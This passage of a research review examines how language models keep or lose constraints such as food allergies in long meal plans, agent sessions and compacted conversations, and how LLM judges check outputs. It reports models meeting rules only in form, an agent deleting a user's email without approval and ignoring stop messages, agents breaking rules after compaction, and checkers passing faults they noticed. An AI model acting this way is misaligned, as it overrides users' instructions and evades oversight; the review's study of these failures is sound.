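| Average satisfaction | 88% | 91% |
| Strict satisfaction | 46% | 62% |
| Plans with at least one forbidden food | 8% | 34% |

Model B has the higher average, but a third of its plans contain something the person must not eat, compared with about one in 13 of Model A's. The average gives a missed calorie target the same weight as a missed allergy, so Model B's accurate calorie counts offset its unsafe food. Model B also has the higher strict score, because most of Model A's failures are harmless misses of the calorie target. A tester should also report the share of plans that meet all four exclusions, regardless of calories.

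Vasileva's percentages can't be used to fill in this table because the test includes only constraints that a program can verify from the text itself, and none of them are medical. Its checks wouldn't detect an ingredient that the text doesn't name, such as the cashews in a jar of pesto.

Models can also satisfy a rule in form only. Among the answers from Vasileva's models that passed the rule to include blocks of code, 82% contained empty blocks. *UNSPECIFIC* (Sharma, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this in news articles written to 39 constraints. According to an LLM judge, GPT-5 Mini's articles met 89.7% of the constraints, but summaries a quarter as long met only 48.4%. Any summary loses some detail, but this drop suggests that the model often met a constraint in a passing detail. Similarly, a meal plan could have "nut-free" in its title and still include cashew pesto.

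Food exclusions are also more likely to interfere with one another than rules about words and sentences are. This person can't replace cow's milk with almond or soya milk, and a pesto made with cashews and Parmesan breaks two exclusions.

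## Constraints across hundreds of generated sections

A model with only one exclusion to follow can still break it if the plan is long enough. A month of meals has 140 items, compared with 35 for a week, and any of them could contain a nut. Prescribing questions with more correct drugs likewise gave models more decisions to get wrong. The violation rate per item may also rise as the text grows, in which case writing the plan in shorter pieces could help. If the rate is constant, shorter pieces won't help, and the model has to make fewer errors per item.

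### Counting violations by day

Suppose that a tester collects 1,000 weekly plans from each of two models, with five items a day, and counts the items that contain a nut:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 | Plans with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 29.7% |
| Rising rate | 14 | 26 | 38 | 50 | 62 | 74 | 86 | 29.7% |

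Both models break the exclusion in 1% of items. If violations are independent, the models also break it in the same share of plans and differ only in their number of violations by day. If these daily patterns continued for four weeks, 76% of the first model's plans would contain a nut, compared with more than 99% of the second's.

The tester has to count every violation in each plan, not just the first, because the share of runs still free of errors shrinks over time whether the error rate is constant or rising, as Serval (2026) points out in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*. The tester should also compare breakfasts with other breakfasts, since muesli is riskier than soup.

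The count could rise even if the model still kept track of the allergy, because a model that avoids repeating dishes may use up the obvious safe ones by Wednesday and then turn to riskier ones. Plans written without the exclusion would show whether nuts become more common later in the week anyway.

Serval's own experiment shows how this can happen. A small model, Qwen3-8B, received 400 records one at a time and had to flag any record whose code it had already seen. Its error rate rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. But the model did not get worse at spotting repeats from 5 or 40 steps back, missing 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 after. Some of the extra errors came from harder items, repeats from 150 or 300 steps back, which occurred only late in the task. The rest came from new codes that the model mistook for old ones.

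Not all models deteriorate quickly. When Sinha and colleagues asked for a long running total in a single reply, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% of its totals correct. If the error rate per step were constant, that would be about one error in 10,000 steps. Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 numbers. But addition has one right answer at each step, and the model has no habit that would lead it to a wrong one.

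### 40 of 100 constrained sections

*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer texts. Its benchmark, VOLTBench, asks for 5 to 500 sections, such as the chapters of a novel, the days of a diary or the functions in a code library. It sends each prompt five times, because a model's answers can vary widely in length. In one part, randomly chosen sections had to begin with a given letter, contain a given keyword and keep to a given theme.

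Most models followed these constraints in texts of up to 50 sections, but their results became worse and more erratic in longer ones. In the 500-section texts, 100 sections carried constraints, and no model wrote more than 40 of them correctly. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 produced fewer correct sections when asked for 500 than when asked for 200.

To look for a cause, He and colleagues measured how much attention two small models gave to the constraints in the prompt as they wrote a 40-section diary. Attention normally spiked at the start of each section. In Qwen2.5-3B, it fell almost to zero after about 1,500 tokens, and the model began to repeat itself. In Qwen2.5-7B, an unusually large spike came just before the model skipped from an early section to the last one.

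The researchers call these traces "diagnostic, correlational". The traces show that attention changed around the time of the failure, so they might be useful as a warning sign. They can't show that the change caused the failure, because a model already stuck in a loop needs little from the prompt and might attend to it less for that reason. Rana's work on forbidden words also suggests caution, because the attention pattern that seemed to explain failures was just as common in successes.

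### Unwritten sections contain no nuts

Many of the models simply stopped writing. These are their average results when He and colleagues asked for 100 sections:

| Model | Sections written | Words written |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 176 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 1,198 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7 | 959 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21 | 1,854 |
| LongWriter-8B (trained for long texts) | 45 | 6,320 |

VOLTBench counts the constrained sections that a model completed correctly, so any it never wrote are failures. Suppose a model is asked for 500 sections, with 100 constrained ones spread evenly among them, and it writes the first 200 perfectly and then stops. It has completed 40 constrained sections, which equals the reported ceiling, without breaking a constraint in anything it wrote. The result is therefore good evidence that these models could not deliver 500 sections to specification, but weak evidence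 that they lost track of constraints while writing.

Stopping early lowers a model's score on VOLTBench, where constraints require something to be present, such as a keyword, but it would raise the score on an exclusion, because a missing section can't violate one. If all 100 sections had to be free of nuts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would pass at least 98 of them by leaving them out. A test of exclusions should divide violations by the number of items the model wrote, and report separately how many plans it finished.

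GLoBo, a method from He and colleagues, also makes a model write more. It sets the probability of ending the text to zero until the last section and blocks closing phrases such as "I hope these". Once a section is long enough, it makes the next section's title more likely. Qwen2.5-7B wrote an average of 15,651 words in the 100-section task with GLoBo, compared with 445 without it. Because this is an intervention, it is better evidence than the attention traces about why the texts were short. The model could write more, but it ended too soon or skipped ahead.

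The comparison used simple prompts without the letters, keywords and themes, so it doesn't show whether the model would have followed constraints in the added text. In a meal plan, every extra day would also give the model more chances to include a nut.

### Longer outputs from other models

*LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on seven tasks, including writing biographies from lists of facts, repairing code and simulating a simple machine step by step. Each task had target lengths of about 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Between the shortest and longest versions, DeepSeek-R1's average score fell from 63.9 to 42.3 out of 100, and GPT-4o's fell from 56.2 to 25.0.

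Several of these tasks measure the share of facts or steps that the model gets right. That share should stay level if the error rate per item is constant, so the decline hints that the rate rises in longer versions. But the longer versions also had more source material, and the scores penalise truncated answers and, in some tasks, answers of the wrong length. In the machine simulation, one wrong step can also make later steps wrong.

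Xiao and colleagues then examined failures by one model, Qwen3-32B, in 1,400 samples. GPT-5 labelled the failures and people checked the labels. In 14.0% of the failures, the model followed instructions less well as its answer went on, which is the category closest to a rising failure rate. In 30.4%, it did the easy parts of the request and ignored the harder constraints, and in 17.0% it never finished reasoning. The researchers did not score exclusions separately.

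Newer models are much less likely to stop after two sections. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, GPT-6 Astra wrote about 7,100 words per plan when there was no length cap, and none of its 30 plans was shorter than 5,794 words. Some models now write too much. When plans were capped at 3,000 words, 27 of 30 from Claude Opus 5 reached the cap. Such models can easily write a 35-item meal plan, so early stopping should rarely hide their violations.

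*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models and provides the best recent evidence on constraints in longer documents. Each prompt gives a topic and usually an outline, with constraints on particular sections, such as writing one section in German. The scores are weighted averages over constraints, so they are closer to average satisfaction than to strict satisfaction.

| Model | Constraints attached to sections | Constraints on the whole text |
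|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

When the constraints applied to individual sections, GPT-5.5 scored at most 0.02 lower on long documents than on short ones. Adding constraints elsewhere in the document barely affected how well the leading models handled a given section, but the much smaller GPT-5 nano did clearly worse. But the long documents had only about nine sections with text, so they provide little evidence about documents with hundreds of sections.

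A food allergy applies to the whole text, and the models did worse on whole-text constraints. That is a reason for concern, but the two columns come from different sets of tasks, and the whole-text tasks had no outline. The generator also did not check whether constraints conflicted, so some requests may have been contradictory. A language model scored some of the constraints and agreed imperfectly with human annotators (an F1 of 0.73). As in LongWeave, the results do not separate exclusions from other constraints.

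### No count of a prohibition by position

No published study appears to report how often a model violates a standing prohibition, such as "no tree nuts", at each position in one long output. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that compliance with prohibitions declines over conversation turns, but unlike a single long output, a conversation adds new messages between the rule and the answer.

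The closest result for a single output is Vasileva's finding that forbidden letters in short essays appeared mostly near the start, at a median position 7.8% of the way through. Vasileva interprets this as a clash with the model's first choice of words, after which violations are much less likely. But the figure is probably based on only the first forbidden letter in each failed answer, and first violations come early even at a constant rate. For example, if an essay has six forbidden letters at random positions, the first falls in the opening fifth 74% of the time. The finding therefore doesn't show that later text is safer.

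*Gatsby Without the 'E'* (2025) applied letter bans to a longer text, the first 200 paragraphs of *The Great Gatsby*. It mainly measured how closely the new paragraphs matched the originals and how many grammatical mistakes they contained. A similar experiment could count violations in each paragraph, ideally banning a food category instead of a letter.

### Writing the plan one day at a time

Software can ask for each day of a diet separately and repeat "no tree nuts" in every request. This keeps the rule close to each item, and the model writes only five items per request. Leaving the earlier days out of the request also leaves out any mistakes in them. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, models that didn't reason first were less likely to follow one error with more when the earlier history was removed.

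How much this helps depends on which row of the first table is right. If the rate is a constant 1%, seven days planned separately contain a violation as often as one weekly plan, 29.7% of the time. If the rate rises during the plan, each day would instead have day 1's rate of 0.28%, and only about 9% of weeks would contain a nut. Splitting the plan does not prevent knowledge errors, which can occur on any day.

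Generating each day in a separate request creates other problems. Without Monday's menu in the prompt, the model may repeat Monday's dinner on Tuesday, and if that dinner contains a nut, the mistake can recur all week. The model also can't keep to a weekly budget or a weekly limit of two portions of fish. Including all the earlier days in each request would solve this, but the prompt would grow long again and could carry old mistakes forward.

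A short list of dishes already used, plus the running totals, might be a better compromise. Serval had Qwen3-8B number each record, with irrelevant text before every message. The count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs, but in none when software supplied the last correct count each time. The supplied number has to be right, because when Serval planted a wrong count in the history and gave no reminder, the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs.

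Software should therefore add up the totals from a food database instead of relying on the model's arithmetic. *NutriGen* (Khamesian, Arefeen and colleagues, 2025) compared the calories stated in one-day meal plans by ten models with US government figures. GPT-4o's average error was between 24 and 75 kcal for nine of the ten test profiles and 563 kcal for the other. An error of 50 kcal a day in the same direction would add up to 350 kcal over a week.

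Repeating the exclusion itself is less certain to help. In *Drift No More* (2025), a small model that had exceeded its word limit returned to it immediately after a reminder of the original constraints, but this is a single example. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) tested warnings that named the broken constraint and found that models still followed constraints less well than they could recall them. When Serval repeated the full rules before every record, all eight runs on one machine made an error in spotting repeats within 25 steps. No run made that error so early without the repetition.

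Repeatedly banning a word can also make it more common. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) describes a document-writing system built on an open model weaker than the leading ones. In that system, one adjective appeared 11, then 18, then 29 times over successive attempts to ban it by name. Rewording the ban did not work, but changing what the instruction asked for did. For a diet plan, each day's request could list safe breakfasts and snacks alongside the exclusion. Keeping the exclusion is safer because the model might add something that isn't on the list.

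None of these tests compares a diet plan written all at once with the same plan written day by day, and no published study appears to either. The comparison would need three versions: a whole week in one request, seven separate requests that each repeat the rule, and seven requests that also include the dishes and totals so far. Counting the nut violations on each day would show whether splitting the plan lowers the violation rate. Counting repeated dinners and missed weekly limits would show whether splitting makes the plan worse in other ways.

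## Rules stated early in a long session

When people ask for a meal plan one day at a time, the request is spread over several turns, and they often mention an allergy long before they ask for a menu. By the time the model writes the menu, the instruction to avoid the allergen may have little effect on the output, or the software may have dropped it from the context to save space.

### An allergy mentioned in the first turn

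In *CURATE*, Alberts, Lupu and colleagues (2024) tested ten chat models on five-turn conversations. In the first turn, the user states a serious personal risk, such as a severe dairy allergy, along with three harmless facts. Three trivia questions follow. In the fifth turn, the user asks, with some enthusiasm, whether to do something that the risk makes dangerous. The 337 cases in each scenario cover allergies, phobias, physical limitations and trauma. A response passed if it mentioned the risk and took proper account of it.

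When only the user was involved, the models passed 75.1% of the time on average. Some of the larger models passed at least 94% of the time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo passed 27.9% of the time. The average pass rate fell by 22 percentage points when the user also mentioned someone close to them who loved the activity, such as a Pad Thai lover when the user is allergic to peanuts. With three such people, the pass rate was 43.2%. Mentioning three people with unrelated tastes lowered it much less, so most of the drop came from the conflict rather than the extra text.

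The conversations were short, and everything the user said was still in context. The results are therefore weak evidence about forgetting, but good evidence that models can give other people's wishes more weight than a user's allergy. In the scenario with two other people, the researchers added one sentence to the final question, asking the model to consider the user's "personal risks, sensitivities and constraints". The average for six models rose from 47.8% to 94.6%. The added sentence doesn't name the allergy or explain the danger, so most of the failures were oversights. A request to be "helpful and harmless" raised the average only to 51.5%.

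The pass rate of Llama 3.1 405B fell from 84.9% to 64.9% when the researchers swapped the roles, so that a companion was at risk and the user wanted the activity. A user cooking for an allergic guest is in the same position.

Llama 3.1 405B, which had the highest score of the ten models, also judged the answers. Two of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with nearly all its verdicts, so bias in the judging probably isn't a large problem. A bigger limitation is that the models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a retest with current ones. The averages also combine four kinds of risk. In early trials the models handled allergies better than the other risks, so the failure rate for allergies alone was probably lower than the average.

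### Twenty-five turns with one policy file

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Yeran Gamage, April 2026) tested 12 models in longer conversations. Each model acted as an agent, meaning it could use software tools, and investigated a simulated website failure. In the second turn, it read a policy file with eight rules, which were not repeated afterwards.

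Three of the rules required every reply to start with the word "STATUS", include an incident number, and end with an audit tag. The other five banned bullet points, headings, code blocks, the first person, and the word "however". After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a full written report of the incident, and a program checked it against the rules. The experiment had 4,416 trials, usually 30 for each combination of model, length, and set of tools.

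The table gives the share of reports that followed a rule when the model had only its three basic tools:

| Model and rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3: no bullet points | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3: no code blocks | 100% | 93% | 73% | 77% | 80% | 53% |
| Mistral Large 3: no "however" | 100% | 90% | 97% | 97% | 93% | 100% |
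| Mistral Large 3: incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5: no bullet points | 60% | 37% | 30% | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| Qwen 3.5: closing audit tag | 47% | 23% | 40% | 40% | 43% | 33% |
| Gemma 4 31B: no bullet points | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Mistral often kept one rule and broke another in the same report. At turn 13, every report contained the incident number and 63% contained bullet points. An operator who checked only for the number would have concluded that the model was still following the policy.

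The decline did not affect all prohibitions. Mistral almost never wrote in the first person or used "however", even at turn 25. Habit may explain the difference, as it did with forbidden words, because technical reports usually contain lists and code but rarely need "I". Some requirements also failed. Qwen left out the closing tag in more than half of its reports at every length.

### What the model can copy from its own replies

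Each reply that contains the incident number adds another example to the context, and later replies can continue the pattern even if the policy file has little influence by then. A reply without bullet points doesn't show whether the model followed a rule or simply had no use for a list, so it gives later replies no similar pattern to continue. Once a reply breaks the rule, later replies can copy its bullet points.

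Gamage considers this explanation but favours another, in which the policy file receives a smaller share of the model's attention as other text accumulates. Failures did become more common as the number of tokens grew. But Gamage also ran the conversations with 20 extra tool descriptions, which added about 10,000 tokens. These lowered Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point rule from 73% to 50% at turn 5, yet from turn 10 onwards compliance was no lower with them than without them. If the amount of text were the main cause, the extra descriptions should have lowered compliance at the later turns too.

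Another of the models, Nemotron 120B, fits the copying explanation better. It included the incident number in only 37% of reports at turn 5 but in all of them at turn 25. To separate the two explanations, Gamage proposes a test, which nobody has run, that gives the model a long history in which every earlier reply follows all the rules. If copying drives the decline, the model should then continue to avoid bullet points.

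The reports may also have been longer, since a longer investigation produces more findings, and a longer report has more places for a list. Gamage did not adjust the results for length.

All eight rules concern formatting, so the percentages don't measure how quickly a model would stop accounting for an allergy. Gamage recorded results for individual rules in only four models, and one of them, Gemma, broke no rules without the extra tools. For the other eight models, the data show only whether a report broke any of the rules. Between turns 5 and 25, the share of reports that broke at least one rule rose from 3% to 47% for Llama 3.3 70B, showed no clear trend for GPT-4.1, and was close to 100% from the start for GPT-4o.

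A menu without nuts, like a report without bullet points, doesn't show that a rule was followed. A user could ask the model to make the rule visible, for example by naming the nut-free substitute wherever a dish normally contains nuts. The model could then copy that pattern from one menu to the next. A "nut-free" label alone would be riskier, because the model could keep printing it, as Mistral did with the incident number, even after the dishes began to include nuts. No study described here tests either idea on menus.

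### Resuming an old task

People also leave a task and return to it later without repeating the conditions. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, built 103 such cases from tasks involving files, email, money, calendars, network requests and scripts. In one, the user asks an agent to delete a data file but make a backup first. The next 84 messages are about Kyoto, Japanese writing and Bauhaus architecture. The user then asks the agent to resume the earlier task and delete the file. The backup condition still applies and is still in the context.

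Each case came in four versions. The conversation in between was either short or about 6,000 tokens long, and the final request either restated the condition or left it out. The table shows how often a model completed the task but broke the condition, averaged over five runs of each case:

| Model | Short conversation, condition not restated | Long conversation, condition restated | Long conversation, condition not restated |
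|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |

The researchers' main figure for GPT-5.5 is slightly lower, at 11.5%. It counts only cases where the model met the condition when the user restated it and broke it when the user did not.

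The models failed when they had to recover the condition from far back in the conversation. The final request, "delete the file", doesn't mention a backup and could sound as if the user has dropped the condition. That wording alone doesn't explain the failures, because GPT-5.5 broke the condition only 1% of the time in short conversations that ended with the same words. Length alone doesn't explain them either, because the models rarely broke the condition in long conversations when the user restated it. These models can read far more than 6,000 tokens.

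The conditions in this test were all required steps, such as making a backup, yet most requirements in Gamage's test held up well. The results may differ because Gamage's models printed the incident number in reply after reply, whereas a long chat about Kyoto contains no backups to imitate. If so, whether a model keeps following a rule depends less on whether the rule demands or forbids something than on whether the recent conversation shows it being followed. A model would likewise be at risk of overlooking an allergy that the user mentioned before an hour of unrelated questions.

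### When a summary replaces the conversation

In compaction, a model replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, which may omit the rule. Chen (2026) tested how this process affects rules in *Governance Decay*, using nine scripted sessions. Each session states a rule, continues with routine work and ends with a request that would break the rule. In one, the agent must not email anyone outside the company, and the user later asks it to send a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks what the agent does.

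With the full conversation in context, the seven models broke no rules in 189 runs. After one compaction, they broke a rule in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When no rule was given, the models took the action it would have forbidden 47% of the time, so compaction undid roughly two thirds of the rules' effect.

In 405 compacted contexts from five of the models, read by an LLM judge, the agents broke the rule only when the summary had left it out. They violated it in 38% of the 315 cases where it was missing and in none of the 90 where it remained. Chen had deliberately altered some of the histories in that sample, but a recheck of 81 compaction runs by three judges gave almost the same split, with violations in 40% of the 63 runs where the rule was missing and none of the 18 where it remained.

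A summary that omits the rule might also have other flaws, so Chen tested on GLM-5.1 whether the omission itself caused the violations. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary left it out, and in 0% when Chen added the rule back to the same summary. The rate was also 0% when the model read an uncompressed conversation of 5,900 tokens, which rules out length as the cause.

GLM-5.1's clean record in the main test came from its summaries. Chen had three models write summaries for one another and found that which model wrote the summary mattered more than which model read it. GLM broke the rules in 7% of runs after reading its own summaries and 53% after reading DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's rate was 93% with its own summaries and 13% with GLM's. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the gaps are large. Testing a model that can see the whole conversation therefore doesn't show that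 it will follow the rules in an app that compacts the conversation, especially if a different model writes the summaries.

### Which rules a summary loses

Shorter summaries are more likely to omit the rule. When Chen reduced the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated summarizing makes the problem worse, since each new summary can only draw on the previous one. In another test, violations rose from 0% before any summarizing to 78% after four rounds.

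It also matters where the rule is stored. Software usually places the developer's instructions in a system message, a block of text ahead of the conversation, and some programs leave it intact when they compact. In a test with three models, Chen delivered the same rules through four channels:

| Where the rule was | Rise in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 percentage points |
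| User's message | 50 |
| Entry in the agent's memory | 45 |
| Document or other tool output | 33 |

Someone who types "I'm allergic to tree nuts" into a chat is putting the rule in the place with the largest rise.

The rise in violations also depended on the kind of rule. Violations of rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit or a ban on outside email, rose by 50 points. Violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6, because models often follow those norms without being told. A rule about a nut allergy belongs in the first group, since cashews are harmless to most people and a model has no general reason to leave them out.

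Chen deliberately set a tight word limit, so 30% may be too high for ordinary use. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied compaction in a widely used coding program, using leading models on tasks of hundreds of thousands of tokens. In one set of tasks, the agent had to rebuild a piece of software under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and no program derived from the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two.

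For the models with the largest contexts, compacting earlier and more often did not measurably change task scores. Salle and colleagues explain that the agent saves its work in files, which it can reread after a compaction, whereas the rules exist only in the conversation. A long meal-planning session could fail in the same way. The model could reopen Monday's saved menu and write new ones in the same style that look just as good, but no saved file would mention the allergy.

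In records of real programming sessions, the same researchers found that summaries omitted instructions on how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Summaries are meant to let the work continue, and a description of the product helps with that more obviously than a prohibition does.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Lost in Context Compaction*, 2026) inserted instructions into conversations of about 100,000 tokens and found that summaries and other compaction methods kept only 17% of the instructions on average. In one set of conversations, some methods kept about 90% when the text was only 10,000 tokens long. The average is low partly because the researchers built many of the long conversations by joining unrelated ones, in one set about 128 at a time, and a summariser could reasonably treat an instruction from the first one as expired. But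 no method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 instructions that occurred naturally in programming tasks.

### The deleted inbox

A well-known example is from February 2026, when Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting messages. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue explained that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that "it lost my original instruction". The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026).

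The diagnosis is Yue's own, and neither account includes the summary that the agent worked from. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she sent it several messages telling it to stop. The contrast with the test inbox does fit her explanation. Testing a rule on a small job first can therefore be misleading, because a short session may never get long enough to trigger compaction.

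Wang and colleagues based an experiment on the incident. An agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, reviewed a simulated inbox under the instruction not to act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, a neutral message such as "continue" led it to delete email without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the instruction was missing from the summary.

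The rule survived in 25 summaries and was lost from 75. The agent deleted email in 37% of the sessions where the rule was missing, close to Chen's 38%, and in 8% (2 of 25) of those where it was present. Chen found no violations when the rule was present, so the two sets of results agree on the main cause but differ on how much protection a surviving rule gives.

### Repeating the rule and storing it separately

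Repeating a rule brings it closer to the answer, which helps when the model still has it but overlooks it. Storing the rule outside the conversation keeps compaction from removing it, but the software still has to insert the stored copy into the context before the model writes. The studies tested several versions of these remedies:

| Remedy | Study | Failures without it | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|---|
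| General reminder to consider the user's risks | Alberts and colleagues, six models | 52.2% | 5.4% |
| General reminder in a long conversation | Shen and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B | 31.1% | 28.0% |
| Stored rule, inserted when relevant | Shen and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B | 31.1% | 4.3% |
| Rule restated once after compaction | Wang and colleagues, inbox test | 30% | 13% |
| Stored rule, inserted after every compaction | Chen, seven models | 30% | 0% |

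The rows come from different tasks and models, so results are directly comparable only within a row, except for the two rows from Shen and colleagues, which share a model and a set of cases. In those two rows, the general reminder helped very little, while inserting the actual rule removed most of the failures. A general reminder leaves the model to find the rule itself, which was easy in a five-turn conversation but apparently hard for a small model searching 6,000 tokens of chat. For someone with an allergy, repeating "no tree nuts" with each request should therefore work better than writing "remember my dietary needs".

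Restating the specific rule was also enough to cut GPT-5.5's violations in the resumed tasks from 12.4% to 1.0%. Repeating the allergy list at the end of a prescribing question had a similar effect. It is less clear how often to repeat a rule in a long conversation. Gamage recommends repeating it at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3, the points by which compliance with the bullet-point rule had fallen to about half. An allergy exclusion would need a much stricter threshold. Gamage writes that repetition restores compliance but reports no test of this.

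Restating the rule once after compaction may not be enough. In Wang and colleagues' inbox test, the agent still deleted email in 13 sessions even though the first message after compaction repeated the instruction. The summary may be the cause. In one of these sessions, it described the job as deleting promotional email and spam, when the user had only asked for suggestions, so the restated rule conflicted with a false account of the task.

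Chen's method stores the exact wording of each rule and reinserts it after every compaction, which adds about 47 tokens. The seven models had no violations in 189 runs with this method. That result is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1.6%, which is still too high for a severe allergy. The agents completed 99% of permitted requests, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, compared with 90% when the rule was just part of the conversation, so the method did not make them overcautious. Putting the rule in the system message worked equally well against compaction, but normally only the people who run the software can do that.

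A rule has to be recognised before it can be stored separately. Wang and colleagues used a language model to pick out instructions and append them to the summary, which kept over 90% of them, up from 17%. That could still lose nearly one allergy in ten. A meal-planning app can avoid the problem by giving users a form for their allergies, so that no model has to find them in a chat. Stored rules also need updating. If tests later show that the person can eat almonds, the old entry will still exclude them. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, argue for keeping safety rules as explicit records with a version and an expiry date, which would make such changes easier to manage.

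Even with the stored rule back in the request, Qwen3.5-4B broke it in 4.3% of cases. Shen and colleagues then added a program that compared each proposed action with the stored rule before the agent could carry it out, which lowered the figure to 1.9%. When they used the program without restoring the rule to the request, the figure was 2.1%, although the agent completed slightly more tasks safely with both.

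## Language models as safety checkers

The program that Shen and colleagues added to their agent compared each action with a stored rule. Meal plans and prescriptions are harder to check this way, because the checker has to work out what each item contains. Developers often give this job to a second language model, called an LLM judge, which checks the finished plan before anyone uses it. This is one form of post-hoc verification.

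### What the checker sees and what follows a flag

A language model checking a plan needs the plan, the constraint and a question. *Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical prompt to test models that review prescriptions. The model receives the patient's details, the prescription, definitions of 14 types of error, and an instruction to act as an experienced clinical pharmacist. Two of the errors are prescribing a drug despite a known allergy to it or to a related drug, and failing to record a required allergy test. The model must either name the problem and suggest a correction, or reply with a fixed phrase meaning it found no errors.

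The software can then withhold a flagged plan, pass it to a dietitian or pharmacist, or send it back to the first model with the objection. A false alarm wastes someone's time or removes a safe dish. A missed fault may do more harm than having no check, because people may read a plan less carefully once it has passed.

The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that the checker flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags. Paired discrimination combines the two. A tester takes a correct output, makes a copy with one fault in it, and shows the checker each version separately. Then

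paired discrimination = flag rate on the faulty versions − flag rate on their correct twins

A paired discrimination score of 1 means the checker flags every faulty version and none of the fault-free twins. A score of 0 means it flags both equally often. A checker that flags 80 of 100 menus with an added nut, and 30 of the same 100 menus without it, scores 0.5.

The comparison pairs faulty cases with correct twins because some outputs look suspicious with or without a fault. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a customer-support desk where an agent might, for example, issue a refund without checking the customer's eligibility. Four of the six fault types left the agent's final reply unchanged. A model that read only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the correct twins just as often, so its paired discrimination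 was zero. A smaller model that could see every step flagged 99% of all the faults, but also all 100 correct cases.

### 416 faulty records from a simulated hospital

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, applied the same method to medical work. The agents in this study used a simulated hospital records system to look up test results and place orders, such as a dose of potassium. Ghafouri collected 193 records of these tasks done correctly, 137 from AI agents and 56 from scripts, and made 416 copies of them, each with one fault.

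There were eight types of fault: the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or too low, a wrong unit, an order that ignored a test result, a skipped laboratory check, a misreported value, an order reported as placed but never sent, and a wrong code for a drug, test or referral. Six open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters judged every record. The table shows their average results when the prompt told them to examine each step:

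| What the judges saw | Paired discrimination, final answer unchanged by the fault | Paired discrimination, final answer changed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus data from the patient's record | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

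When the prompt asked for an overall verdict instead, judges given only the final answer flagged 56% of the correct records and could not distinguish correct records from faulty ones. They missed even faults that changed the answer, because a wrong potassium value looks normal without the patient's data to compare it with. Adding that data raised discrimination on misreported values by 0.64.

Misreported values remained the hardest fault to catch. Even with everything in view, the judges flagged only 49% of them. Showing the judges the agent's reasoning lowered discrimination on these values by 0.18 without improving the overall result. Ghafouri also read 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the judge noted that the value contradicted the record, then passed it anyway. A checker can evidently make the same kind of oversight error as a model that writes a plan.

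Nine of the faults were tenfold overdoses that Ghafouri's rules placed in the most dangerous category. Five of the judges caught all nine when given all the information. Medical training does not guarantee a better checker. MedGemma 27B, the only judge with extra medical training, missed four of the nine, and its overall discrimination was 0.73, compared with 0.81 for Gemma 3 27B, the general model of the same size. However, nine cases is a small sample, and MedGemma scored slightly higher than Gemma in another test, a review of British patients' medicines.

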